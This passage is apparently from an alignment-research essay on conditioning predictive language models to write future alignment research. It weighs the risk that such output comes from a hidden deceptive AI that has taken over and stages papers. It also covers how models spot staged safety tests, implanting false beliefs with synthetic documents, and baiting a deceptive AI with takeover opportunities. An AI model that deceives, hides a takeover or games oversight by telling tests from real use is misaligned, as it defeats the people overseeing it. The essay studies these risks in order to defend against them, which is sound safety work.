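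### Counting rare outputs

Another approach is to run the model without the condition and count the samples in which the event occurs. The condition's wording then doesn't matter, because the person or program checking the samples can accept any description of the event. The main problem is that rare events require many samples. If none of $n$ samples contains the event, the standard 95% interval for its probability runs from zero to about $3.7/n$. Thus 10,000 samples without the event would show only that its probability is probably below about 1 in 2,700.

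The group needs a lower bound for the condition, however, because a condition is safe when it is probable enough. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove lower bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The method treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. An algorithm follows branches that are fairly probable and where the model's internal activity resembles its activity for harmful answers, then adds up the probabilities of those that a checker flags. The branches don't overlap, so the sum can't exceed the true probability, however poor the search is.

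With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers in any of the reported comparisons, so its lower bound was zero. The tree search almost always proved a positive lower bound, ranging from about $10^{-34}$ to 1 in 750,000. If the tree search worked equally well for conditions, it could prove that a condition is within the limit, but the group would need a lower bound of at least 1 in 10,100. None of the reported bounds came close, perhaps because the true probabilities were that low too. The tree search gives no upper bound, and the upper bounds from sampling were between about 4% and 28%.

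If an estimate will do instead of a proof, importance sampling reaches rare events with far fewer samples. The user draws from an altered distribution $q$ in which the event is common, then weights each sample by how much more or less likely it was under the original distribution $p$:

$$P(E)\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i\text{ contains }E].$$

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared estimation methods on transformers with one to four layers. They searched for inputs that made a model output one particular token, an event with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They had found the true values with about 4 billion samples and allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by extrapolating from the network's internal activity, and both beat naive sampling.

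*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from chat models with up to several billion parameters. The altered distribution came from an unsafe copy of the model, made by adding a "harmful" direction to its internal activity. The estimates matched brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000, almost exactly the group's limit. The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises the event.

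The same experiments suggest that an estimate can depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each. Rewording one request changed the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%, a difference of 21 bits, though the meaning hardly changed. These models were trained to refuse such requests, which may make them unusually sensitive to phrasing. Still, it seems unwise to estimate how improbable a condition is using one wording and then use another.

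The method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* needs only the model's responses. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones by keeping the most extreme samples, generating new ones near them and repeating. Four rounds that each keep the top tenth reach an event with probability 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often prompts lead to extremely long answers, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates depend on the artificial distribution of prompts they sampled from, and the researchers warn against treating the estimates as rates in actual use. This kind of method would suit the group's paper, whose ten steps already form a chain of 1-in-4 events.

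### Extrapolating past the samples

Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in their tests. For each prompt, they measure the probability $p$ of a bad output and convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score decreases roughly in a straight line as that score increases. They fit this line to the ten highest-scoring prompts in a small test and extend it to predict the highest score in a much larger set.

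The study used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten (3.3 bits) of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (5.6 bits), which is over 40% of the group's limit. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. The study also assumed that later prompts came from the same distribution as the tested ones, but deliberately written conditions move away from ordinary prompts. The method doesn't measure the probability of any particular condition, so the group would do better to use it for a series of queries, where it could show that the worst prompt will be much riskier than the average one.

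Sampling exposes the group to the same risk it is trying to measure, and 10,000 samples already use up its entire 1% tolerance. Working up the chain of ten steps would be worse, since by the last step about half the samples would come from the manipulator. The group could have a simple program count how often the event occurs, so that nobody reads the samples, but the program would have to recognise the event.

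### The prior of a hidden manipulator

The prior probability of a manipulated source is the harder number to estimate, because almost every method above depends on recognising the event. A deceptive AI would make a staged research paper look like honest work, so a judge can't count the staged ones. Angell and colleagues warn that a strong misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that evade detection. Matched texts don't help either, because the honest paper and the staged one may be identical. Forecasters can't build up a record of calibration on this question, because if an AI has taken over and hidden the fact, no later observation will reveal it.

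The group also needs an upper bound on this prior, but the tree search gives only lower bounds. To show by plain sampling that the prior is below 1 in a million, the group would need about 3.7 million samples, none of them manipulated, and a judge it could trust on every sample.

One partial substitute is to ask the model who wrote a text. Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, and the article ended by stating that an AI writer had written it. When they put the question at the top of the page instead, the model gave the name Sophia. They suggest that the model may have inferred an AI author from the article's style, although training beyond pure prediction may have biased it. Such an answer gives some evidence about AI authors in general, most of which are harmless, but none about an AI that works through human authors.

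Wu and Hilton hope for methods that can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. Their example is a program that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. An estimate from a model's internal activity could in principle work the same way for rare outputs. Someone would still have to define the event precisely, and there is no agreed definition of "a deceptive AI arranged this" in terms of a network's activity.

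The prior also changes over time. Hubinger and colleagues point out that every unusual public action taken on a model's advice is a sign that something strange is happening, so it slightly raises the probability that a later model assigns to a manipulative AI. An estimate made for one model and date may therefore be too low for the next.

How much this matters follows from the odds formula. With a 1% tolerance, the limit in bits is

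$$b=\log_2\frac{1/99}{P(M)/(1-P(M))},$$

so a prior ten times higher lowers the limit by $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits. The last column shows the actual risk if the group assumes a prior of 1 in a million and sends its six-step, 12-bit query.

| Actual prior of a manipulated source | Limit in bits | Steps allowed | Risk of the six-step query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 million | 16.6 | 8 | 0.04% |
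| 1 in a million | 13.3 | 6 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.0 | 4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.7 | 3 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0 | 98% |

Probably no one can currently defend an estimate of this prior to within a factor of 100. If the group's estimate of 1 in a million could be a factor of 100 too high or too low, the limit is between 6.7 and 19.9 bits. A cautious group would use the lower figure. If it also allowed 3 bits for error in the condition's own probability, it would have 3.7 bits left, enough for one of the ten steps.

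## Wording a condition so that the model takes it as real

The 13.3-bit limit protects only against manipulation. A condition can stay well below it and still be useless, because the model may treat the text as a parody or as something a user typed into a language model. This risk depends on what event the research group describes, when it happens, who reports it and in what format, which labels and supporting documents the group adds, and what it leaves out.

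### The event and its date

The event in the condition only has to produce a text that the group can copy. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* describes a plan that would solve alignment on paper while ruining every chance of using the solution. Such a plan would be good to condition on, even though it would be terrible to carry out. A political victory or a researcher's unspoken skill is of little use as a condition unless somebody in the predicted world explains it in a manual or a long interview.

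The same post recommends using hindsight. Suppose it is now clear that researchers pursued an agenda that failed when a rival one would have worked, and that they chose between the two more or less by accident. A past in which they chose the rival is then a fairly probable condition with a valuable result. It still adds some bits of improbability, since the winning idea may have been unlikely at the time.

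The date is harder to get right. The group's paper comes from the next twelve months, but the model was trained only on text from the past. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such a model might assign a higher probability to somebody having already produced the paper than to a document from the future being in its training data. It would then predict a present-day text with a future date, which would often be fiction.

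In tests published in early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The results were mixed. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when the text contained no obvious clue to the year. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of Democratic success in midterm elections when the date given was a year without midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They also dropped an earlier example in which a future date had seemed to improve the model's answers.

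More recent measurements show that models separate past from future, but that a date in the prompt changes only part of their behaviour. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", where the next word is normally "was". A model's implied current year is the first year for which present or future forms become more likely than past ones. In 13 models trained only to predict text, it was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. The researchers then gave models with further training as assistants a different current year in a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The models stated the new year when asked in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verbs changed to match in only 1.7%. Further training on text with shifted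 years moved the implied year to the target in one of eight models.

So a future date at the top of the group's prompt may do little to make the model predict from that date, though the experiment did not test whether models take future-dated documents as genuine. If the group leaves the date out, the model will fill in the date it finds most likely, perhaps one before its training data ends. A full solution is even less probable by that earlier date than within the coming year, so the condition would use more bits. Hubinger and colleagues are agnostic about whether it is better to predict the future or an altered present.

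### Source and format

The model also has to work out where a text comes from. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a training set that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. If $f$ is the source, the model's prediction is

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{text})=\sum_f p(\text{next}\mid\text{text},f)\;p(f\mid\text{text}).$$

The last factor is the model's estimate of the source, which whoever writes the text controls, because it depends entirely on the text so far. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can be enough to get a Reddit continuation. The group can write its opening in the style of a careful journal, but a parodist can do the same, so style is fairly weak evidence that the work is real.

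The format still matters, because models are very good at spotting artificial text. Most of the evidence comes from safety testing, where developers worry that a model will behave differently if it recognises a staged scenario as a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified its own transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The giveaways were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When the researchers took the openings of real conversations and generated only the next reply, the rate of transcripts labelled as tests stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real use.

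Genuine openings also help make longer scenarios realistic. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), Lim and Neo cut off real programming sessions partway through and had one AI model play the user and continue them with another model. A judge compared each transcript with real sessions and picked the more realistic one. The continued sessions won 42% of these comparisons and their untouched originals 43%, while scenarios invented from scratch won 29%. Almost all the variation in realism (92%) was between sessions, so it hardly mattered which model continued a session or which situation the researchers steered it towards. This suggests the group should start its prompt with real material, for example several genuine papers from one journal, and keep the invented part short and at the end.

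However, a realistic format does not hide unusual content. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. For ordinary tasks, the best model they tested could tell a staged transcript from a real one only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But when the task gave the models an opportunity to sabotage safety research, they could tell the difference, often because the situation was so sensitive and the stakes so high. The group's paper in the condition has the same problem, because the improbable part is what it claims to have solved.

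All these experiments used assistant models and mostly measured what a model can detect when asked. A model that can recognise an artificial document may not use that ability when it continues one.

### Screening the prompt, and why disguise may fail

Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a second model to distinguish real documents from prompts, and using only conditions that it classifies as real. The second model would have to be at least as good at telling them apart as the main model. The user can leave out evidence that is impossible to fake, such as a complete camera image from the future, and let the main model fill the gap. But the main model might detect that exactly the hard-to-fake evidence is missing.

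In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this screening in safety testing. They had a model write several candidates for each step of a staged scenario. A copy of the model under test criticised the candidates, and after two rounds of revision another copy chose the most realistic one. They then compared the finished transcripts with real ones, where a win rate of 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable.

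| Model under test | Win rate without screening | Win rate with screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Screening clearly helped, but the models still picked out the staged transcript most of the time. The scenarios also drifted from what the researchers wanted to test, especially with GPT-5.5 as the critic. Its criticisms took the scenario's purpose into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A screening model would probably also shift the group's condition, from a paper that solves the problem to one that makes some progress on it. That would be safer, but the group would have to notice that it was now asking for something different.

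Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any disguise will hold up against a strong model, because some facts are much easier to check than to invent. Their example is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them, but finding them is far harder. If a genuine document would contain something like this, the user can't forge it. A model may also notice more ordinary inventions. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, the model Kimi K3 remarked that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". The group's paper would presumably contain a decisive argument, which the group doesn't have, so it has to end the prompt before that point.

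A test by Williams and colleagues suggests that copying real material works better than inventing it. They used a model to simulate the results an AI agent gets from its software tools, and had another model pick which of two transcripts was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no outside help. This rose to 49.5%, close to an even split, when the simulator had the original transcript, the actual code, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. But the group is asking about research that nobody has done yet, so it has much less to copy from.

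The other hope is that it does no harm if the model recognises the prompt. The model could still predict what would follow if the text were real, rather than how the user would have continued typing. Hubinger and colleagues find this plausible but uncertain, since it depends on which data the model learned to predict in training. Even if the model learned to predict the right data, it could treat the text as a published prompt, so developers might have to remove published prompts from the training data.

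A condition can also be imposed without writing the document. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a second model's verdict, for example that an image contains a dog, instead of supplying a particular image. The model then has no forged text to detect. The simplest way to impose such a condition is to filter unconditioned samples, which for the 20-bit paper takes a million samples, the same number as a quantilizer.

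### Labels for date and address

Metadata labels on training documents specify the source more directly. Hubinger and colleagues propose adding tags with the date and web address at random points in every training document. The developer would commit to keeping these tags as accurate as possible and make that commitment obvious to the model. A user could later put a false tag in a prompt, such as a forum's address with a future date. The model should have learned to rely on the tags, provided no false ones ever enter the training data. In Castillo and colleagues' formula, the source is then given, so the model no longer has to estimate it from the text.

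Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried a simple version on models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. They put the web address before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. Addresses then affected what the models produced. One model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly after the address of a trivia site, but 53.6% after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Wikipedia's address made toxic text several times less likely. A made-up address, factquizmaster.com, also improved the answers, so a site's name can affect the output even if the model has never seen the site. A label can therefore work as a hint about style without making the model treat the document as genuine. Gao and colleagues measured accuracy and tone, which are weak evidence of whether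 a model believes that a reported event took place.

Dates can work the same way. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) found that training with a date before each text helped a model memorise facts that change over time and made it better calibrated about future changes. But in experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with metadata tags were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. A group using such a model should probably either include the tag every time or supply plenty of text.

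### Training the condition into the model

A condition can also come from further training. The user has a model write thousands of documents in which the event has happened, then trains the predictive model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this with prompting. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using either 40,000 invented documents or the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts. One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F).

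Both methods got the model to use most of the false facts in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven. When the researchers challenged the model, for instance by telling it to reason from first principles or having another model argue with it, it often dropped the prompted beliefs but kept most of the trained ones. The trained beliefs it dropped were mainly those that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

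Slocum and colleagues also looked for a pattern in a smaller model's internal activity that would separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They could detect most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, which included every invented event from after the model's training data ended. This is encouraging for the group, whose condition is also about recent or future events. But the invented events were ordinary news, like a country withdrawing its application to join an international bloc, and a solution to alignment is much more surprising.

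The pattern the researchers found responded partly to how "normal" a text seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Supporting documents should therefore mention the event in passing, as real ones often would, without repeatedly calling it extraordinary.

Training a new model for every condition takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag stating the fact. They could then put a new false fact in the tag without retraining. They counted an answer as a success only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. The original 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 9% of the time on simple questions. When its answers relied on the fact, they almost always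 mentioned the tag or the prompt, so the model was treating the fact as part of a prompt. Success rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000.

These beliefs were less robust than the ones trained in individually, and the model often abandoned them when a user pushed back. Beliefs about events after the training data ended were especially weak, because the model had no other information about those events and attributed them to the tag. So the tag works worst for the kind of event the group needs, even though ordinary training on documents handles such events well.

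Training on invented documents also conflicts with the commitment to honest labels. A model that has learned that its training data contains forgeries may become less likely to treat later documents as real. Slocum and colleagues report some evidence that the method still works on models that have learned about it, but they are uncertain about its effect on much more capable systems.

### What corroborating documents cost

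The remaining way to rule out fiction is to add evidence. Besides the analyses by other experts and the repeated sightings of the paper online, Hubinger and colleagues suggest news reports from reliable sources and cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers. Signatures would be good evidence against a parody, but the group couldn't produce a valid one without the researcher's secret key, and an invalid one would be easy to detect.

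Every added document has a price, which the group can work out for its 20-bit paper. Suppose the model assigns the following probabilities to the title appearing: 1 in a million on a real solution, 1 in 10,000 on a parody, and 1 in a million on a paper that a deceptive AI has arranged. With only the title to go on, the text is almost certainly a parody. The group then adds two corroborating documents. Each has a 50% chance of existing if the work is real and a 0.1% chance if it is a parody. The deceptive AI can supply both with certainty. The three probabilities become

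$$\begin{aligned}
\text{real:}\quad & 10^{-6}\times 0.5^2 = 2.5\times10^{-7},\\
\text{parody:}\quad & 10^{-4}\times 0.001^2 = 10^{-10},\\
\text{manipulated:}\quad & 10^{-6}\times 1^2 = 10^{-6}.
\end{aligned}$$

| Corroborating documents | Real | Parody | Manipulated | Manipulated to real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1 to 1 |
| One | 31% | 6% | 63% | 2 to 1 |
| Two | 20% | 0.01% | 80% | 4 to 1 |

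The two documents practically eliminate parody, but the paper is now four times as likely to come from the deceptive AI as from honest researchers. The second document makes things worse overall because it removes the remaining 6% chance of parody but lowers the chance of real work from 31% to 20%. A believable form helps rule out fiction, but not a deceiver who can produce the same form.

If a document exists with probability $r$ when the work is real and $s$ when it is a parody, conditioning on it multiplies the odds of parody against real work by $s/r$ and uses $\log_2(1/r)$ bits of the limit, or 1 bit when $r$ is 50%. The group's more modest request, for six of the ten steps, has 12 bits of improbability, which leaves room for one 1-bit document but not two. That one document may well be worth adding. If a parody of the smaller paper is also a 1-in-10,000 event, the text has a 29% chance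 of being a parody without the document and less than 0.1% with it. Adding it raises the risk of manipulation to 0.8%, still within the 1% tolerance. A second document would raise that risk to 1.6% and barely reduce the chance of parody.

The best documents to condition on are those that would almost certainly exist if the work were real. A document with a 95% chance of existing adds only 0.07 bits of improbability. "Other researchers have discussed the proof in detail" therefore adds less improbability than an endorsement by a particular professor, and the condition that the paper did not appear on April 1st adds almost none.

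The calculation also assumes that the documents are independent. Somebody who has faked one endorsement as a joke will probably fake a second, so two endorsements on the same page are much weaker evidence than reports from separate sources. If the group has an AI write the documents, the documents may share a recognisable style. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model could then predict the AI that wrote them instead of the world they describe.

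### What to leave unsaid

Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* shows how removing details from a condition can improve it. The post considers setting a trap for a deceptive AI called Alice by describing a world in which taking over would be easy and seeing whether she does it. In the first version, all of humanity has promised to hand its military hardware and factories to any superhuman AI that comes forward, which Alice might well find suspicious. In the second, only the leaders of country X have made the promise, in return for help in destroying country Y. The prompt doesn't explain why they want this, so the model can fill in the most likely reason, perhaps a war that X is losing. The last version specifies only that there are opportunities that would benefit a superhuman AI and significantly harm humans, which leaves Alice even fewer details to find suspicious.

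Details in a condition can also contradict each other or the rest of the world. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a video with subtle violations of the laws of physics, which a model might take for a scene from an animated film. Very unlikely conditions could also make the predicted people suspicious. If a company kept asking a model for interviews with Bill Gates and acting on the answers, the predicted Gates might work out that he was running a company from inside a simulation, and it is unclear what he would do then.

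*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* has the same tension between detail and breadth. To predict a world that has agreed to cooperate on alignment, it proposes writing fake press statements, news articles and research papers about the agreement, followed by a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030". It also advises using the broadest sufficient condition, but real documents name people, places and dates, so a prompt that named none would look artificial.

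The group can reduce this conflict by separating the details that the format requires from those that the group merely likes. If a paper needs to name a laboratory, the group can draw the name at random, as it does with the wording, and it can leave out the month of publication. The six-step request then contains a few genuine papers from the same journal, a tag with the year, the new title and one report that other researchers have discussed the work. If that report has a 50% chance of existing, the condition comes to 13 bits, just within the limit of 13.3.

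## Splitting one improbable request into several modest ones

The group's request uses 13 of its 13.3 bits but covers only six of the paper's ten steps. Each step alone has only 2 bits of improbability, so the group could ask for the paper in pieces. It could have the model work through all ten steps in one long context, send ten separate queries with no reference to each other, or send the queries in turn and put each answer into the next prompt. Only the separate queries make manipulation less likely, and only if the steps don't depend on each other.

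### Ten steps in one context

Suppose the group asks for the first step, redraws until the text reports a success, then asks for the second step in the same context, and so on. Each stage succeeds naturally 1 time in 4. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of the whole sequence is the product of the stages:

$$P(S_1,\dots,S_{10})=P(S_1)\,P(S_2\mid S_1)\cdots P(S_{10}\mid S_1,\dots,S_9)=\left(\tfrac14\right)^{10}.$$

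The bits therefore add up to 20, the same as for a single request for the whole paper. A deceptive AI would be certain to deliver every step, so each success multiplies the odds that it is the source by 4. The probability reaches 0.4% after six steps, 21% after nine and 51% after ten.

Each step looks modest because its probability of 1 in 4 is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The later steps even seem easier, because the model's total probability of success, counting the deceptive AI, rises from 25% for the first step to 41% for the tenth. A group that tracked its success rate might mistake this for progress.

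The group uses bits by discarding failures. If it accepted whatever the model wrote at each stage, it would use no bits, but only about two in a million attempts would produce a complete paper, one by the researchers and one by the AI.

The same applies to prompting a model to think step by step. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this makes a good reasoner a more likely author and divides a hard prediction into easier ones, which gives the model more computation. The extra computation can make the prediction more accurate, but it doesn't change whose reasoning the model is predicting, so the rest of the condition still has to point to a human author.

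### Separate queries on independent parts

Separate queries are different because each one starts again from the prior. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives formulas for a plan with two independent steps, whose natural probabilities are $x_1$ and $x_2$. With $n$ again as the model's prior probability of a world without a manipulator, a single query for both steps gives an honest result with probability

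$$\frac{n x_1x_2}{n x_1x_2+1-n},$$

and two separate queries both give honest results with probability

$$\frac{n x_1}{n x_1+1-n}\times\frac{n x_2}{n x_2+1-n}.$$

The second expression is larger when

$$n\,(n x_1x_2+1-n) > (n x_1+1-n)(n x_2+1-n).$$

Multiplying out, cancelling $n^2x_1x_2$ and dividing by $n(1-n)$ leaves a simple criterion. Two queries beat one exactly when

$$x_1+x_2+\frac{1-n}{n}<1.$$

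If manipulation is rare, the last term is tiny, and splitting lowers the risk as long as the two probabilities, $x_1$ and $x_2$, add up to less than 1. One joint query multiplies the prior odds of manipulation by $1/(x_1x_2)$, while the risks of two separate queries add up to $1/x_1+1/x_2 = (x_1+x_2)/(x_1x_2)$ times the prior odds.

The post's example has an easy step with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.1. At $n=0.99$, the left side of the criterion is 1.01, so splitting is slightly worse. The joint query gives an honest result 89.9% of the time, and the separate queries 89.8%. If the easier step had probability 0.5 instead, the joint query would fall to 83.2%, but the separate queries only to 89.0%. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only when both parts are fairly hard.

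The post also considers doing one step in the real world and querying the other, which always comes out worse than querying both at once. In the example, carrying out the easy step and querying the hard one succeeds 81.7% of the time. But this assumes that a failed attempt at the easy step ends the plan, which might be right for a risky action but is too harsh for research. A group can try the easy step first, then query only the hard step if the attempt succeeds, or both steps if it fails. As long as the failure doesn't show that the easy step was harder than it looked, this works 90.7% of the time, which is better than either kind of query alone.

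For the group's ten steps, the gain from splitting is enormous, provided that they are independent.

| Queries | Steps in each | Bits in each | Chance that any output is manipulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 51% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.008% |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.004% |

Splitting the paper in half already brings the risk well within the 1% tolerance. With ten separate queries, the total risk is 0.004%, so the group could ask for 250 such papers before reaching the limit for a series. If each query also includes a supporting report with a 50% chance of existing, the total only doubles, to 0.008%.

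Dividing the steps further would barely reduce the total risk. Two 1-bit queries have the same total risk as one 2-bit query, so twenty queries would be no safer than ten. If the group could cut the paper anywhere, $k$ equal queries would have a total risk proportional to $k\cdot2^{20/k}$. The minimum, at about 14 queries of 1.4 bits each, is only 6% lower than the risk with ten.

### When the parts depend on each other

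The probability of 1 in 4 for each step assumed that researchers had already managed the earlier ones. If step seven builds on the first six, somebody can publish it only in a world where researchers have solved all seven, so the condition has 14 bits of improbability instead of 2. The conditions in ten separate queries for such steps would have 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 bits. The chance that at least one output is manipulated would be about 64%, so the group would do better to ask for the whole paper once.

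The group can sometimes get around this by asking for a conditional result. Mathematicians often publish theorems of the form "if A holds, then B follows", and a paper that proves step seven assuming the first six may be no less likely than any other 2-bit step. But the group has to state the assumption precisely, which may be impossible until someone has done the earlier work. The pieces also have to fit together, but each query may sample a different imagined world, whose researchers may have chosen different definitions.

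Dependence between steps can also make it safer to ask for everything at once. If two 1-in-4 steps always succeed or fail together, their joint probability is still 1 in 4, so one query carries half the risk of two. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* notes that its formulas assume fixed, independent probabilities, which fits steps that might go wrong better than steps that might take too long. A step that takes two years on average is almost certain to finish within ten years, but quite likely to take more than one. Separate queries help with this because they give each of the ten steps a full year. If that raised each step's probability from 1/4 to 1/2, the total risk of the ten queries would halve.

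Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the user could also ask the model how to split the request, by conditioning on researchers having found a promising way to divide up alignment research. This condition is less improbable than one in which researchers have finished the work.

Jermyn proposed something similar in 2022. The user would ask for a copy of an alignment forum as it will be in five years, or sooner if five years leaves too much time for a dangerous AI to appear. Other queries would have the predicted researchers spend more time on the problems the user considers most important, or ask them what they wish the field had done instead. The user would run all of these in parallel and combine the results. Jermyn expected this to work well if alignment is broad, meaning that it divides into many subproblems, and badly if it is deep, so that most of the work is serial. (How much capability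 a user gives up by losing serial work is a separate matter.)

### How many queries can run in parallel

For 2-bit queries at a prior of 1 in a million, the user should expect one bad run in about 250,000 independent runs, by the $1/p$ rule of thumb from Hubinger and colleagues. Their 1% tolerance limits the user to 2,500 runs.

These figures assume that the group knows the model's prior. If it doesn't, the risks of the queries are correlated, and the total risk grows more slowly than their sum. Suppose the group is 99% confident that the prior is 1 in a million but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100. A single 2-bit query then has a 0.039% risk. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 39%, but the risk that at least one of 1,000 queries is manipulated is only 1.4%. Most of that 1.4% comes from the case in which the prior is 1 in 100, where the first hundred queries would almost certainly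 include a manipulated one.

So for a user who is unsure of the prior, running fewer queries lowers the risk less than ruling out the high prior would. Cutting the series from 1,000 queries to 100 lowers the risk from 1.4% to 1.0%, while ruling out the high prior would lower it to 0.4% even with all 1,000. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* leaves open how well a model could determine whether a manipulator exists, given that such an AI has to influence the world to meet the condition but otherwise tries to hide.

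### Feeding one result into the next query

If each step depends on the one before, a user may be tempted to present the answer to one query as an existing paper in the next prompt, so that the predicted researchers can build on it. Jermyn described this as importing research from the future. The user asks for the next five years of research, conditions on that research existing today, and asks for another five years.

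Jermyn and Hubinger et al. reject the idea for the same reason. A year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, and a powerful AI is one of the few things that could explain its appearing overnight.

By the group's numbers, the improbability builds up quickly. The first step has a 1 in 4 chance of appearing within the coming year. If it is equally likely to appear on any day of that year, the chance that it appears today is 1 in 1,460. A prompt that presents the result as published today therefore starts at 10.5 bits of improbability, and requesting the second step brings the total to 12.5 bits, barely within the limit. The third query has to present two results at once, which brings it to 14.5 bits and a 2.3% risk even if both appear in a single paper. By the tenth query the figures are 28.5 bits and 99.7%, far worse than the 51% for requesting the whole paper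 directly. The true figures could be worse still, because the model's training data may show that nobody was close to a result.

The group could instead give each result the date it would naturally have appeared and ask what came next. That avoids the overnight surprise, but it creates one long timeline in which the bits add up as they do in a single context. A longer timeline also gives somebody more time to build a dangerous AI. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists as an open question how to do serial work without this growing risk.

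Hubinger and colleagues note that the improbability cannot compound forever, because at some point the model will correctly infer that a predictive model like itself wrote the research. They don't find this reassuring, since the model may not expect such a predictor to be aligned. If it infers that it wrote the text itself, almost any continuation counts as a correct prediction, because whatever it writes next is what it would write next. This makes it very hard to guarantee anything about the output. When outputs are fed back in, a system that isn't a pure predictor might also choose its early answers to make the later questions easier to predict.

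A user can still read one answer and use it to decide what to ask next. Jermyn sees no problem with this, because the answer never enters the predicted world. But the new question may itself add improbability. If the first answer suggests that approach B is the most promising of eight, and the group then conditions on researchers having chosen B, that choice can add as much as 3 bits of improbability.

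### Publishing each result first

The group could check the first step and publish it before asking for the second, so no one would have to pretend that the paper exists.

This does not help with a model whose training ended before the paper was published. Although the paper is real, the model has no way to confirm this, so the paper is as improbable to it as a forged one. The group would need a model trained on later data that includes the result and people's reactions to it.

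The first step no longer has to be supplied to the later model as a condition, but it can still count as evidence of a hidden manipulator. If the model assigns probability $a$ to such a result occurring without a manipulator, the result raises the model's odds of a manipulator by up to a factor of $1/a$. Suppose the model's training data shows that research groups openly use predictive models and that such results have become routine, so that $a$ is 0.9. Ten publications then raise the odds by a factor of 2.9, or 1.5 bits. If $a$ is only 0.25 for each result, they raise the odds by 20 bits, and the group has gained nothing over a single context.

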